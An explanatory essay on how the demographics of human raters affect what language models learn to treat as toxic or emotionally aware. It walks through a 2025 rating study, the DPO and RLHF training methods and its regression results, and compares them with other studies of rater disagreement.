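# How raters' sex, politics and race change what language models learn to treat as toxic or emotionally aware

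## How people's ratings become a model's behaviour

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. A model trained only this way can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions, keep a civil tone, or respond sensibly to somebody who is upset. Developers add those habits in later rounds of training, partly with the help of raters, people who read a model's responses and score or compare them. Training then makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

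Raters disagree partly along lines of sex, politics and race, so a developer who recruits mostly from one group may end up with a different model from a developer who recruits from another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, compared how groups had scored the same responses, and trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings.

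Ratings are only one part of how a modern model is trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the later training into imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preference training is for qualities no program can check, mostly tone, style and judgment. Other language models now supply many of the preference labels because they are far cheaper than people. Outsiders don't know the balance between human and machine labels in the latest models, but Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

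### The rater's screen

Ali and colleagues recruited their raters through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Each rater read five prompts, each with one response from a model, and scored every response on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical gender bias. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts touched on gender, and many came from collections that researchers use to provoke bad answers. A model without safety filtering wrote the responses, so that raters would see both offensive and harmless text.

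One of the prompts asks, in coarser words, why women are such a nuisance. The response rejects the premise and calls women a blessing to humanity, describing them as intelligent, caring, nurturing and able to bring balance and harmony to any situation. A rater has to decide whether this response is toxic and whether it is emotionally aware.

The survey defined both terms but gave no examples. Toxicity was language that shows "rudeness, disrespect, threats, or attacks on particular cultural, racial, or gender groups". Emotional awareness was a model's ability to "correctly identify and consider the user's emotions". These definitions narrow the question but leave much to the rater's judgement. It is unclear whether the first counts rudeness only when it targets a group. One rater could find the response about women courteous, while another finds it disrespectful to praise women for being nurturing.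 Under the second, raters had to judge whether the model identified emotions "correctly", but the prompts came from existing datasets. Raters could not ask whether the person who typed the complaint was angry, joking, or testing the model.

If a question asks who is president of the United States, a rater who marks the wrong name as right has made a mistake, and a developer can throw the rating out. Lambert contrasts this with a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no answer key shows which is better. Toxicity and emotional awareness lie somewhere between the two cases. Most readers would call open threats toxic, but beyond those the rating depends on what the reader considers rude or considerate. A response can also be both toxic and emotionally aware. Another prompt in the study asks about a man who killed a little girl, and the response is a long fantasy of violent revenge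 that matches the user's apparent fury and is full of threats. Raters judged 20.8% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well.

Ali and colleagues report that ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases, where even "agree" against "strongly agree" counted as a difference. Each response had about three raters on average, and three people picking at random among five options would differ 96% of the time. So raters agreed somewhat more than chance would produce, but much less than they would on a factual question.

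### From ratings to a preference pair

Developers usually train models on preference pairs rather than scores. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Some developers show raters two responses side by side and ask which they prefer. Others collect ratings first and build the pairs from them. Lambert gives the example of pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

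Ali and colleagues took the second route. They labelled the better-rated response "accept" and the worse-rated one "reject", where better means less toxic or more emotionally aware. Suppose the response praising women gets a 2 for toxicity ("disagree"), and another response to the same prompt, which sides with the user and adds more complaints, gets a 4. The first is labelled "accept" and the second "reject". Scores of 1 and 5 would have produced the same pair, so the labels don't record the size of the gap. Each rater saw only five responses, drawn at random from about 1,760, so the two scores behind a pair will often have come from different people.

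### From pairs to a changed model

The older method for learning from such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses the contractors would probably prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

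Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. They also found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the earlier GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which is somewhat reassuring. But GPT-3 had not been trained this way, so it was easy to beat, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

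Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the main method in the study by Ali and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same assumption that most RLHF makes, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference:

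$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a much higher reward for response 1 gives a probability close to 1.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this problem has an exact solution, and that one can read the solution backwards. If a finished model has become more likely to write a response than the starting model was, then the response must have had a high reward. In symbols, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Training then consists of making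 this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}$$

Here:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the other one (the "loser").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write response $y$ to prompt $x$.
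- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model.
- $g(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities: 0 if training has left response $y$ as likely as before, positive if $y$ has become more likely, negative if less.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference; a larger value keeps it closer.
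- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the preference pairs.

Suppose that, of the two responses about women, the praise is the winner and the complaints are the loser, and that $\beta$ is 1 (Ali and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which is equivalent). Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training makes the model twice as likely to write the praise and half as likely to write the complaints, the logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69, their difference is 1.39, $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

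The loss depends only on how much the probability of one response changes relative to the other. If the probability of the praise had dropped to 0.8 of its old value, and that of the complaints to 0.2, the loss would still be 0.22. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one further. A model can therefore learn to avoid what raters disliked without becoming more likely to write the particular response they accepted.

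The next rater finds the praise condescending and the complaints harmless, so the same two responses enter the training data with the preference reversed. The current model's loss on this new pair is 1.61. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly, so the new pair gets four times the weight of the old one (0.8 against 0.2) and the model moves back. With equally many raters on each side, the two effects balance where training began. With 60 raters in favour of the praise and 40 against, they balance when the praise has gained on the complaints by a factor of 1.5.

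The same balance point could come from 100 raters who were all unsure and each leaned slightly towards the praise, or from 60 who were certain of one answer and 40 who were certain of the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single hidden reward, so it cannot represent two camps. If the camps coincide with demographic groups, the choice of whom to recruit determines the balance point the model learns.

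Ali and colleagues also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model writes a batch of responses to one prompt, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The "group" in the name is this batch of responses, not a group of people. With both methods, the team used LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

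### What a demographic group is in these data

Raters in the study chose their own demographic categories and could decline to answer any of the questions. They gave their gender as pronouns, with 549 people choosing she/her, 510 he/him and 18 they/them, while 18 declined. Ali and colleagues call the first two groups "female" and "male", so "sex" is a loose word for what they recorded. For politics, raters placed themselves at one of five points from liberal to conservative. There were few conservatives, so the team merged neighbouring categories into 587 liberals, 300 people in the centre and 208 conservatives. For ethnicity, 748 raters chose White and 138 chose Black or African American.

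The study used the same categories for raters in the United States and Germany, and they fit imperfectly. "Liberal" in the United States means roughly left of centre, while in Germany it often suggests the free-market politics of the FDP party. A Black rater in Berlin and a Black rater in Atlanta would be in the same category despite quite different histories. The categories also overlap, since every rater has a gender, a political position and an ethnicity. A model trained on women's ratings is therefore trained on the ratings of liberal and conservative women, and of White and Black women, in whatever proportions the sample contained.

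Raters within the same group also disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. These values are all low, so a developer who knows that a rater is conservative can predict little about how that person will score a particular response.

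Two groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict their answer. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men call a response toxic, which is about the gap that Ali and colleagues found between the sexes. A randomly chosen woman and man would agree half the time. Only the woman would call the response toxic in 27.5% of pairs, and only the man would in 22.5%. Anyone who guessed a person's answer from the average for their sex would be wrong almost as often as right.

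Training, however, uses thousands of ratings at once, so a tendency too weak to predict one person's answer could still add up to a consistent effect on a model. It could also have no effect. If one group scores every response higher than another group does, but ranks them in the same order, both groups' ratings would give DPO the same preference pairs. Lambert's list of the field's open problems includes who does the rating and whether a lack of diversity among raters measurably affects the model. For groups, the question is what a model trained on only one group's ratings learns if women and men, liberals and conservatives, or Black and White raters score the same responses differently.

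## How men and women, conservatives and liberals, and Black and White raters scored the same responses

In the survey, men were less likely than women to call a response toxic. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call a response emotionally aware, as were Black raters compared with White raters. Ali and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women on emotional awareness, or by politics or race on toxicity. The differences they found are modest, about 5 to 9 percentage points if 40% of the comparison group agrees that a response is toxic or emotionally aware. The evidence is weakest for the difference between conservatives and liberals.

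### Who rated, and what they read

The survey ran from September 2024 to January 2025. Ali and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating above 95% on Prolific. They excluded those who failed attention checks (such as an instruction to select "Neutral"), finished in under five minutes, or showed signs of rushing, such as giving a response the same score on all five qualities. This removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited and left the 1,095. Ali and colleagues do not say which groups the excluded people came from. If one group contained more people who tick "agree" throughout, excluding them would have changed how that group compares with the others.

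The median rater took about ten minutes to get through a consent form, five definitions, five prompts with their responses, 25 scores and the demographic questions. That left an average of less than 24 seconds for each score.

The sample included 563 people in the United States and 525 in Germany. It was young, with 485 raters aged 18 to 30 and only 46 over 60. Of the 208 raters counted as conservative, 98 had chosen "conservative" and 110 "rather conservative". This conservative group probably has more Americans than Germans, since 193 raters named the Republicans as their party and only 84 named either of the two main German parties on the right, the CDU/CSU and the AfD.

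The team found prompts by searching three existing collections for words related to gender: one of attempts to provoke bad answers, one of questions that test for social bias, and BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small open model, wrote the responses. It answered some prompts with no added instruction and others with an instruction to answer as someone who votes for the Republican party, as someone who believes in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on promoting equality. This produced 37,884 responses, of which the team chose 1,761 for people to rate.

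German raters read machine translations that a native speaker had checked, but the translations did not always keep the tone. In the prompt about women from the previous section, the coarse English phrase became *Nervensäge*, a mild word for a pest, so German raters saw a more polite question with the same answer.

Each rater scored only five randomly drawn responses, so the groups scored the same pool but mostly not the same individual responses. The 138 Black raters gave 690 toxicity scores, which would have covered only about a third of the 1,761 responses. The comparison is still fair on average, because no group was more likely than another to get the offensive responses. Chance differences in which responses each group got do add noise, especially for the smaller groups.

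### How the regression separates the groups

Ali and colleagues used a regression to estimate how ratings vary with one rater characteristic while holding the others fixed. Comparing the average scores of Black and White raters directly could mix up race with age and politics if the Black raters were also younger or more often conservative. The regression was a cumulative link mixed model, which is designed for ordered answers. It treats "agree" as more than "neutral" without assuming how much more.

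They first merged the five possible answers into three (disagree, neutral, agree), because some answers were too rare to give stable estimates. In simplified notation, the model is:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating above } j)}{P(\text{rating at or below } j)} = -\theta_j + \beta_{\text{man}} + \beta_{\text{conservative}} + \beta_{\text{Black}} + \dots + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{context}}$$

- $j$ is a cut-off, either "disagree" or "neutral". When $j$ is "neutral", the left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater agrees.
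- $\theta_j$ sets how common the higher ratings are in the reference group.
- Each $\beta$ enters only if the rater has that characteristic. There are also terms for country, age and the other categories of gender, politics and ethnicity.
- $u_{\text{rater}}$ is one person's general tendency to score high or low.
- $v_{\text{context}}$ is a similar term for the context of the response, which appears to mean the instruction the model answered under.

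The reference group is White, liberal women aged 18 to 30 who live in the United States, for whom every $\beta$ is zero. The choice of group affects which comparisons appear in the results, but not the model's predictions.

For men rating toxicity, the estimated $\beta$ is −0.197, which gives an odds ratio of $e^{-0.197} = 0.821$. The model multiplies the odds by this number at both cut-offs, which is why the software's manual, *Package {ordinal}*, lists "proportional odds models" as another name for the method. If 40% of women disagree that a response is toxic, 20% are neutral and 40% agree, the model predicts about 45%, 20% and 35% for otherwise similar men.

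These are the results for the two qualities that Ali and colleagues later used for training. An odds ratio above 1 means the first group gave higher ratings than the second.

| Comparison | Toxicity: odds ratio (p-value) | Emotional awareness: odds ratio (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | 0.821 (0.002) | 1.012 (0.858) |
| Conservatives against liberals | 0.941 (0.497) | 1.271 (0.010) |
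| Centre against liberals | 1.103 (0.183) | 1.067 (0.400) |
| Black against White raters | 1.015 (0.884) | 1.436 (0.001) |
| Germany against United States | 0.930 (0.325) | 1.078 (0.333) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

The other three qualities showed partly the same pattern. Men had lower odds than women of seeing stereotypical gender bias (odds ratio 0.791). Conservatives and Black raters had higher odds of calling a response sensitive and open (1.279 and 1.582). Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly by sex, politics or race, so conservatives and Black raters did not simply score every good quality higher.

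The model has no terms for combinations of characteristics, so it estimates one sex difference across both countries and all ethnicities, and one political difference across Americans and Germans. If the sex difference existed only among conservatives, or the political difference only in the United States, these results would show only an average.

### What "18% less toxic" means

Ali and colleagues write that men "rate responses as 18% less toxic" than women. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in toxicity scores or in the share of men and women who called a response toxic.

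The odds of agreeing are the share of ratings that are "agree" divided by the share that aren't. If women agree that a response is toxic in 40% of their ratings, their odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.821 gives odds of 0.547 for men, which convert back to a share of 0.547/1.547, or 35.4%. Men would therefore agree about 12% less often than women.

By the same calculation, if 40% of liberals agree that a response is emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.271 means that 45.9% of conservatives agree. If 40% of White raters agree, an odds ratio of 1.436 means that 48.9% of Black raters do. In this example, the reported "27%" and "44%" correspond to about 15% and 22% more people agreeing.

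The 40% is an illustration, and the gap between women and men changes with the figure chosen. If 20% of women agree that a response is toxic, the model predicts that 17% of men will, and if 60% of women agree, it predicts 55% of men.

People in medicine often mistake odds ratios for ratios of probabilities. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a trial in which 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. The two ratios are close for outcomes rarer than about 10% and differ more as the outcome gets more common. According to *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, readers and news media tend to make the mistake even when researchers word the result carefully. Readers may make it with "18% less toxic" too, since the phrase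 doesn't mention odds.

Even the converted figures are probably a bit too large. The model includes a personal tendency for each rater, so its odds ratio compares a man and a woman with the same tendency. Comparing all men with all women brings the ratio somewhat closer to 1. If those tendencies had a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the 35% for men would become 36%.

The abstract also contains an error, both in the extended version and in the version published at the AAAI conference. It gives the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness as 27.9%, which is actually the figure for sensitivity and openness. The regression results give 27.1% for emotional awareness, which the body of the paper rounds to 27%. The error is too small to affect any conclusion.

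### How strong the evidence is

The direction of these differences is much better established than their size. The estimates and p-values imply an approximate 95% confidence interval (the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.72 to 0.93 for men's toxicity ratings. For emotional awareness, the intervals are 1.06 to 1.53 for conservatives and 1.16 to 1.78 for Black raters. If 40% of the comparison group agrees, the share of conservatives who agree could be anywhere from 41% to 50%.

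The number of tests weakens the evidence further. The team fitted a regression with 14 coefficients for each of the five qualities, making 70 tests in total. If no characteristic made any difference, an average of three or four would still be significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold. Ali and colleagues found seven and mention no correction for the number of tests.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, aims to limit the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones, here to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. With 70 tests, the limit is 0.0036 for the fifth smallest and 0.0043 for the sixth. Black raters' emotional awareness ratings come fourth and pass, as do men's toxicity ratings, which come fifth with a p-value of 0.002. Conservatives' sensitivity ratings come sixth at 0.006 and fail.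 Their emotional awareness ratings come last of the seven, at 0.010 against a limit of 0.005, and also fail.

The political result, with a p-value of 0.010, would pass if the correction covered six tests instead of 70. A reader interested only in sex, politics and race, and only in toxicity and emotional awareness, could argue for six (leaving the political centre aside). The political result has the third smallest p-value of the six, so it only has to be below 0.025. Researchers can avoid this argument by naming their main tests before they see the data, but Ali and colleagues describe no such plan.

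Raters in the political centre fall between liberals and conservatives on both emotional awareness (odds ratio 1.067) and sensitivity (1.129). This gives the political difference some extra support, because we would expect this pattern if the difference were real and grew with conservatism. The support is limited because the same people scored the same responses on both measures, so the sensitivity scores are not an independent check.

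The team's other publications do not provide independent confirmation. *A Sociotechnical Perspective on Aligning AI with Pluralistic Human Values* (Ali, Kocak and colleagues, 2025) also reports that demographics and political ideology shape the ratings, but it uses the same survey.

The instructions are another reason to be cautious about the results on politics. Some responses imitated a Republican voter, and others a believer in patriarchy. Conservatives may have found the Republican-sounding responses more considerate because they agreed with them, and scored everything else just as liberals did. The context term accounts for raters as a whole scoring the responses written under one instruction higher or lower on average, but not for conservatives and liberals reacting differently to the same instruction. Checking this would require comparing the two groups separately under each instruction,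 which the paper does not report.

If "context" does mean the instruction, the model also has no term for which response a rater saw. Two responses to the same instruction can differ enormously, and the model treats that difference as noise. Because responses were drawn at random, this doesn't favour one group, but a term for each response would have given a sharper comparison. It would probably also have moved the odds ratios somewhat further from 1, since the noise makes groups look more alike than they would on any single response.

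Merging five answers into three means the regression cannot show whether women were more likely than men to choose "strongly agree" over "agree" for toxicity, though any such difference remains in the ratings the team used for training. But merging also makes the results less sensitive to people who habitually choose the ends of the scale. Ali and colleagues do not report the regressions on all five answers, so it is unclear how much the merging matters.

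### How to read the missing differences

The data in the table are too limited to conclude that sex matters for toxicity and that politics and race don't. The interval for conservatives on toxicity runs from about 0.79 to 1.12, which includes the 0.82 found for men. For Black raters it runs from 0.83 to 1.24. Politics or race could make a difference about as large as the one between the sexes, in either direction for race, and this survey could have missed it. The estimate for sex on emotional awareness is more precise, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.15. A difference between men and women as large as the one estimated between Black and White raters would not fit those data.

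Black raters and Middle Eastern and North African raters had the same odds ratio for emotional awareness, 1.436. But the second group had only 23 raters, so its result was not statistically significant (p = 0.100). It would be wrong to conclude that Black raters differed from White raters but Middle Eastern and North African raters did not.

Raters aged 51 to 60 had much lower odds than the youngest group of calling a response helpful (odds ratio 0.594, p < 0.001). This is one of the stronger results in the survey, but it is hard to interpret. The odds were not much lower for raters in their forties (0.943) or over 60 (0.910), although the estimate for the oldest group is imprecise because it included only 46 people. A steady effect of age would not produce a dip in a single decade. Even with such a small p-value, the dip may be a peculiarity of the 94 people in that group.

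Country made no significant difference on any of the five qualities. Germans and Americans may have judged alike, but they read different wording. If the German translations were milder, as in the example above, German raters could have been stricter about rudeness and still given similar scores.

### The spread within each group

The differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within them. The regression assumes that each rating reflects an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1.81 in log-odds. On that scale, men and women differ by 0.197 on toxicity, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Conservatives and liberals differ by 0.24 on emotional awareness, a little more than a tenth, and Black and White raters by 0.362, a fifth. These fractions are upper limits because the 1.81 excludes variation from raters'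 personal tendencies.

Disagreement was also about equally common on all five qualities. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 84.5% of cases for sensitivity, the lowest figure, and in 86.2% for helpfulness, the highest. The survey defined helpfulness as clarity, completeness and relevance, which sounds more objective than toxicity or emotional awareness, so the vagueness of words like "toxic" is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the disagreement probably came from people reading quickly or being unsure whether to tick "agree" or "neutral". How much is unknown, because each person rated each response only once.

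Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement within a group, was higher for toxicity among Black raters (0.44) than among White raters (0.35). Alpha is calculated only from responses that at least two raters in the group scored. With about three raters per response and one rater in eight Black, only about 80 to 100 of the 1,761 responses would have had two or more Black raters, compared with more than a thousand that had two or more White raters. Ali and colleagues give no margin of error for either alpha, and the gap could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that Black raters share a more definite standard of toxicity.

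Raters sometimes found fault with responses they considered emotionally aware. They rated a fifth of these responses toxic and saw stereotypical gender bias in 33.5% of them. A group that gives higher scores for emotional awareness is therefore not necessarily more forgiving of rudeness. Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, but their odds of calling a response toxic were almost the same as those of White raters (an odds ratio of 1.015).

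### What a survey about gender can show about toxicity

One of the example responses the team prints calls Australian women aggressive and badly educated, and much of the offensive text in the pool was probably about women. Women may have rated it as more toxic than men did because they were more often its target, rather than because they are stricter about rudeness in general. Men were also less likely to see gender stereotypes in the responses, which fits both explanations. Separating the two would require responses that insult men or are rude about something unrelated to sex.

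The team did not select any prompts for racial content, so Black and White raters mostly judged text in which race was not the issue. They agreed on average about how toxic that text was, but this is weak evidence of how they would score a response that insults Black people.

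## Whether other studies find the same differences over toxicity and harm

Other studies differ on whether women see more toxicity than men. Men and women gave almost the same ratings in two studies of general social media comments. Women were stricter in two others and more lenient in an older analysis of Wikipedia comments. Black raters were somewhat stricter than White raters in some studies and no different in others. Conservatives were more lenient than liberals towards racist posts, but stricter towards swearing and African American English.

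None of these studies closely repeats the one by Ali and colleagues. Most used comments people posted online, and only one dataset consisted of a model's responses. Raters also answered different questions, some about how toxic or offensive a text was and others about how harmful or unsafe it was.

### Men and women

In the largest study, men and women hardly differed. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each person 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan, and collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments. They chose many comments on which people were likely to disagree, and counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic. With other traits held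 fixed, women's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.952 times men's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the survey by Ali and colleagues, women had 1.22 times men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating (the inverse of the 0.821 for men). Kumar and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a gap that wide. They found odds ratios as close to 1 as 0.901 and 1.126 significant for groups that made up less than a third of their sample, while men and women each made up about half.

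Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used a much smaller but more representative sample for part of their POPQUORN dataset. Their 262 raters matched the United States population in sex, age and race, and each scored 50 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). Women scored the comments 0.022 points lower than men (p = 0.287).

The regression behind this result had a term for each comment but none for each rater, so the result looks more precise than it is. If one unusually strict woman gives fifty scores, they all reflect her strictness and can't be counted as fifty independent pieces of evidence about women. If raters' personal tendencies accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores, the true standard errors would be about three times the published ones, and the difference could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.11 points.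 The gap in the survey by Ali and colleagues was about a tenth of a standard deviation, or very roughly 0.1 points on this scale, so the POPQUORN result does not rule out a gap of that size.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) report in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* that women gave lower toxicity ratings on average than men in Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia analysis. They caution that there are several possible reasons for the difference.

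In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that women rated racist posts as more offensive than men did, by 0.32 standard deviations of the raters' average scores. The study had 641 people in the United States rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were: five that were racist towards Black people, five in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and five that contained swear words. The 0.32 figure isn't comparable with the gap in the survey by Ali and colleagues, which is about a third as large. Averaging several posts per person removes much of the noise in single ratings, so the same difference in opinion produces a larger number.

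Women also gave higher ratings in *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 requests to an AI model on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The researchers chose mostly borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Their regression, like POPQUORN's, had no term for each rater, which matters more here because there were fewer people and each gave 150 scores.

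The material closest to that of Ali and colleagues is DICES, a collection of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters checked the chatbot's last response against 16 or 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other risks. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the response counted as unsafe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 252 raters with a model that did have terms for each rater and each conversation. It put the probability that men and women differ at 89%, but the probability that the difference is large at only 38%.

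The sex difference in DICES also varied with race. White and South Asian women reported more unsafe responses than men of the same group, while East Asian women reported fewer than East Asian men. If this is right, a study's overall sex difference depends on the racial mix of its raters. But there were only 24 East Asian and 46 South Asian raters, counting both men and women. Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters in both India and the United States for 990 of the conversations, and the model has no term for country, so some of the apparent effect for South Asian women may be a difference between countries. Homan and colleagues also note that models that included such combinations of traits predicted ratings about as well as models without them.

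### Black and White raters

Race makes a clearer difference in POPQUORN than sex does. Black raters scored the same Reddit comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and this gap would probably remain after correcting for personal tendencies. But in a separate task, they also scored emails as more polite than other groups did, so part of the gap may come from a habit of choosing higher numbers.

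Sap and colleagues found a similar gap in how offensive raters considered the racist posts. Black raters scored them at 3.85 out of 5 and White raters at 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts. Kumar and colleagues compared all ethnic minorities with everyone else and found an odds ratio of 1.126. The survey by Ali and colleagues could have missed a difference of that size.

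Goyal and colleagues designed their study to compare groups of raters. Through an outside company, they recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who belonged to neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The team had chosen a third of the comments because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. Compared with the control pool, the African American pool had odds ratios of 1.01 for toxicity (not significant), 1.06 for attacks on someone's identity, 0.94 for insults and 1.40 for threats.

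The African American and control pools gave nearly equal toxicity scores overall because their disagreements on individual comments cancelled out. On 12.4% of the comments, their average scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, and each pool was the stricter one about equally often. Two random sets of five people would also differ by a point on some comments, so not all of this disagreement comes from race. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned an identity, which is only slightly more than one would expect, because about two thirds of all the comments did so by design. Goyal and colleagues emphasise the larger contrast with the comments that had none, of which 49.5% mentioned an identity.

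In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of 23 Black raters called this response unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. Across all the conversations, race by itself made no clear difference. The researchers picked the example to illustrate disagreement, so it can't show how common such responses are, but a developer who looked only at average ratings would miss this disagreement.

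### Conservatives and liberals

Political differences depend heavily on the kind of text. In the study by Sap and colleagues, raters who were more conservative found the racist posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Conservatives rated posts in African American English and posts with swear words as more toxic than liberals did, though these associations were weaker. One of the posts in African American English pokes fun at people who get excited about trainers that everybody else will own too, which is hard to read as an attack on anyone. A dataset with enough of all three kinds of post might show no overall political difference, because the opposite differences could cancel out.

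This may have happened in the study by Kumar and colleagues, where the odds ratio for conservatives against liberals was 1.024. Their regression also controlled for religion, and people who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant. In Li and colleagues' sample, conservatives tended to be more religious. If the same was true in Kumar and colleagues' sample, a simple comparison would probably have shown conservatives calling more comments toxic than liberals did.

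Li and colleagues found that liberals gave lower harm ratings than conservatives, the reverse of the pattern for racist posts. Their prompts covered crime, self-harm, sexual content and many other subjects, so racism was only a small part of what people judged.

| Study | What people rated | Sex | Race | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Model responses about gender | Women stricter | No clear difference | No clear difference |
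| Kumar and colleagues | Social media comments | No clear difference | Minorities slightly stricter | No clear difference |
| Sap and colleagues | Posts racist towards Black people | Women stricter | Black raters stricter on offensiveness | Liberals stricter |
| Goyal and colleagues | News comments | Not compared | No clear difference on toxicity | Not compared |
| Pei and Jurgens | Reddit comments | No clear difference | Black raters stricter | Not compared |
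| Homan and colleagues | Chatbot responses | Varies with race | No clear difference | Not compared |
| Li and colleagues | Prompts | Women stricter | No clear difference | Conservatives stricter |

### Targets, attitudes and experience

Some of the conflicts would make sense if people are stricter about text that attacks their own group, as women may have been in the survey by Ali and colleagues. In that case, women would be no stricter than men about miscellaneous Reddit comments, and Black raters would object more to the lynching response.

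But women were also stricter than men about posts that attacked Black people, which this explanation doesn't predict. The explanation also predicts a large sex difference for sexist text, and the one study here that tested this didn't find one. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 19 women and 24 men in the United Kingdom label 1,600 texts as sexist or not. Men labelled texts as sexist more often than women did, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. With so few raters, this is weak evidence either way.

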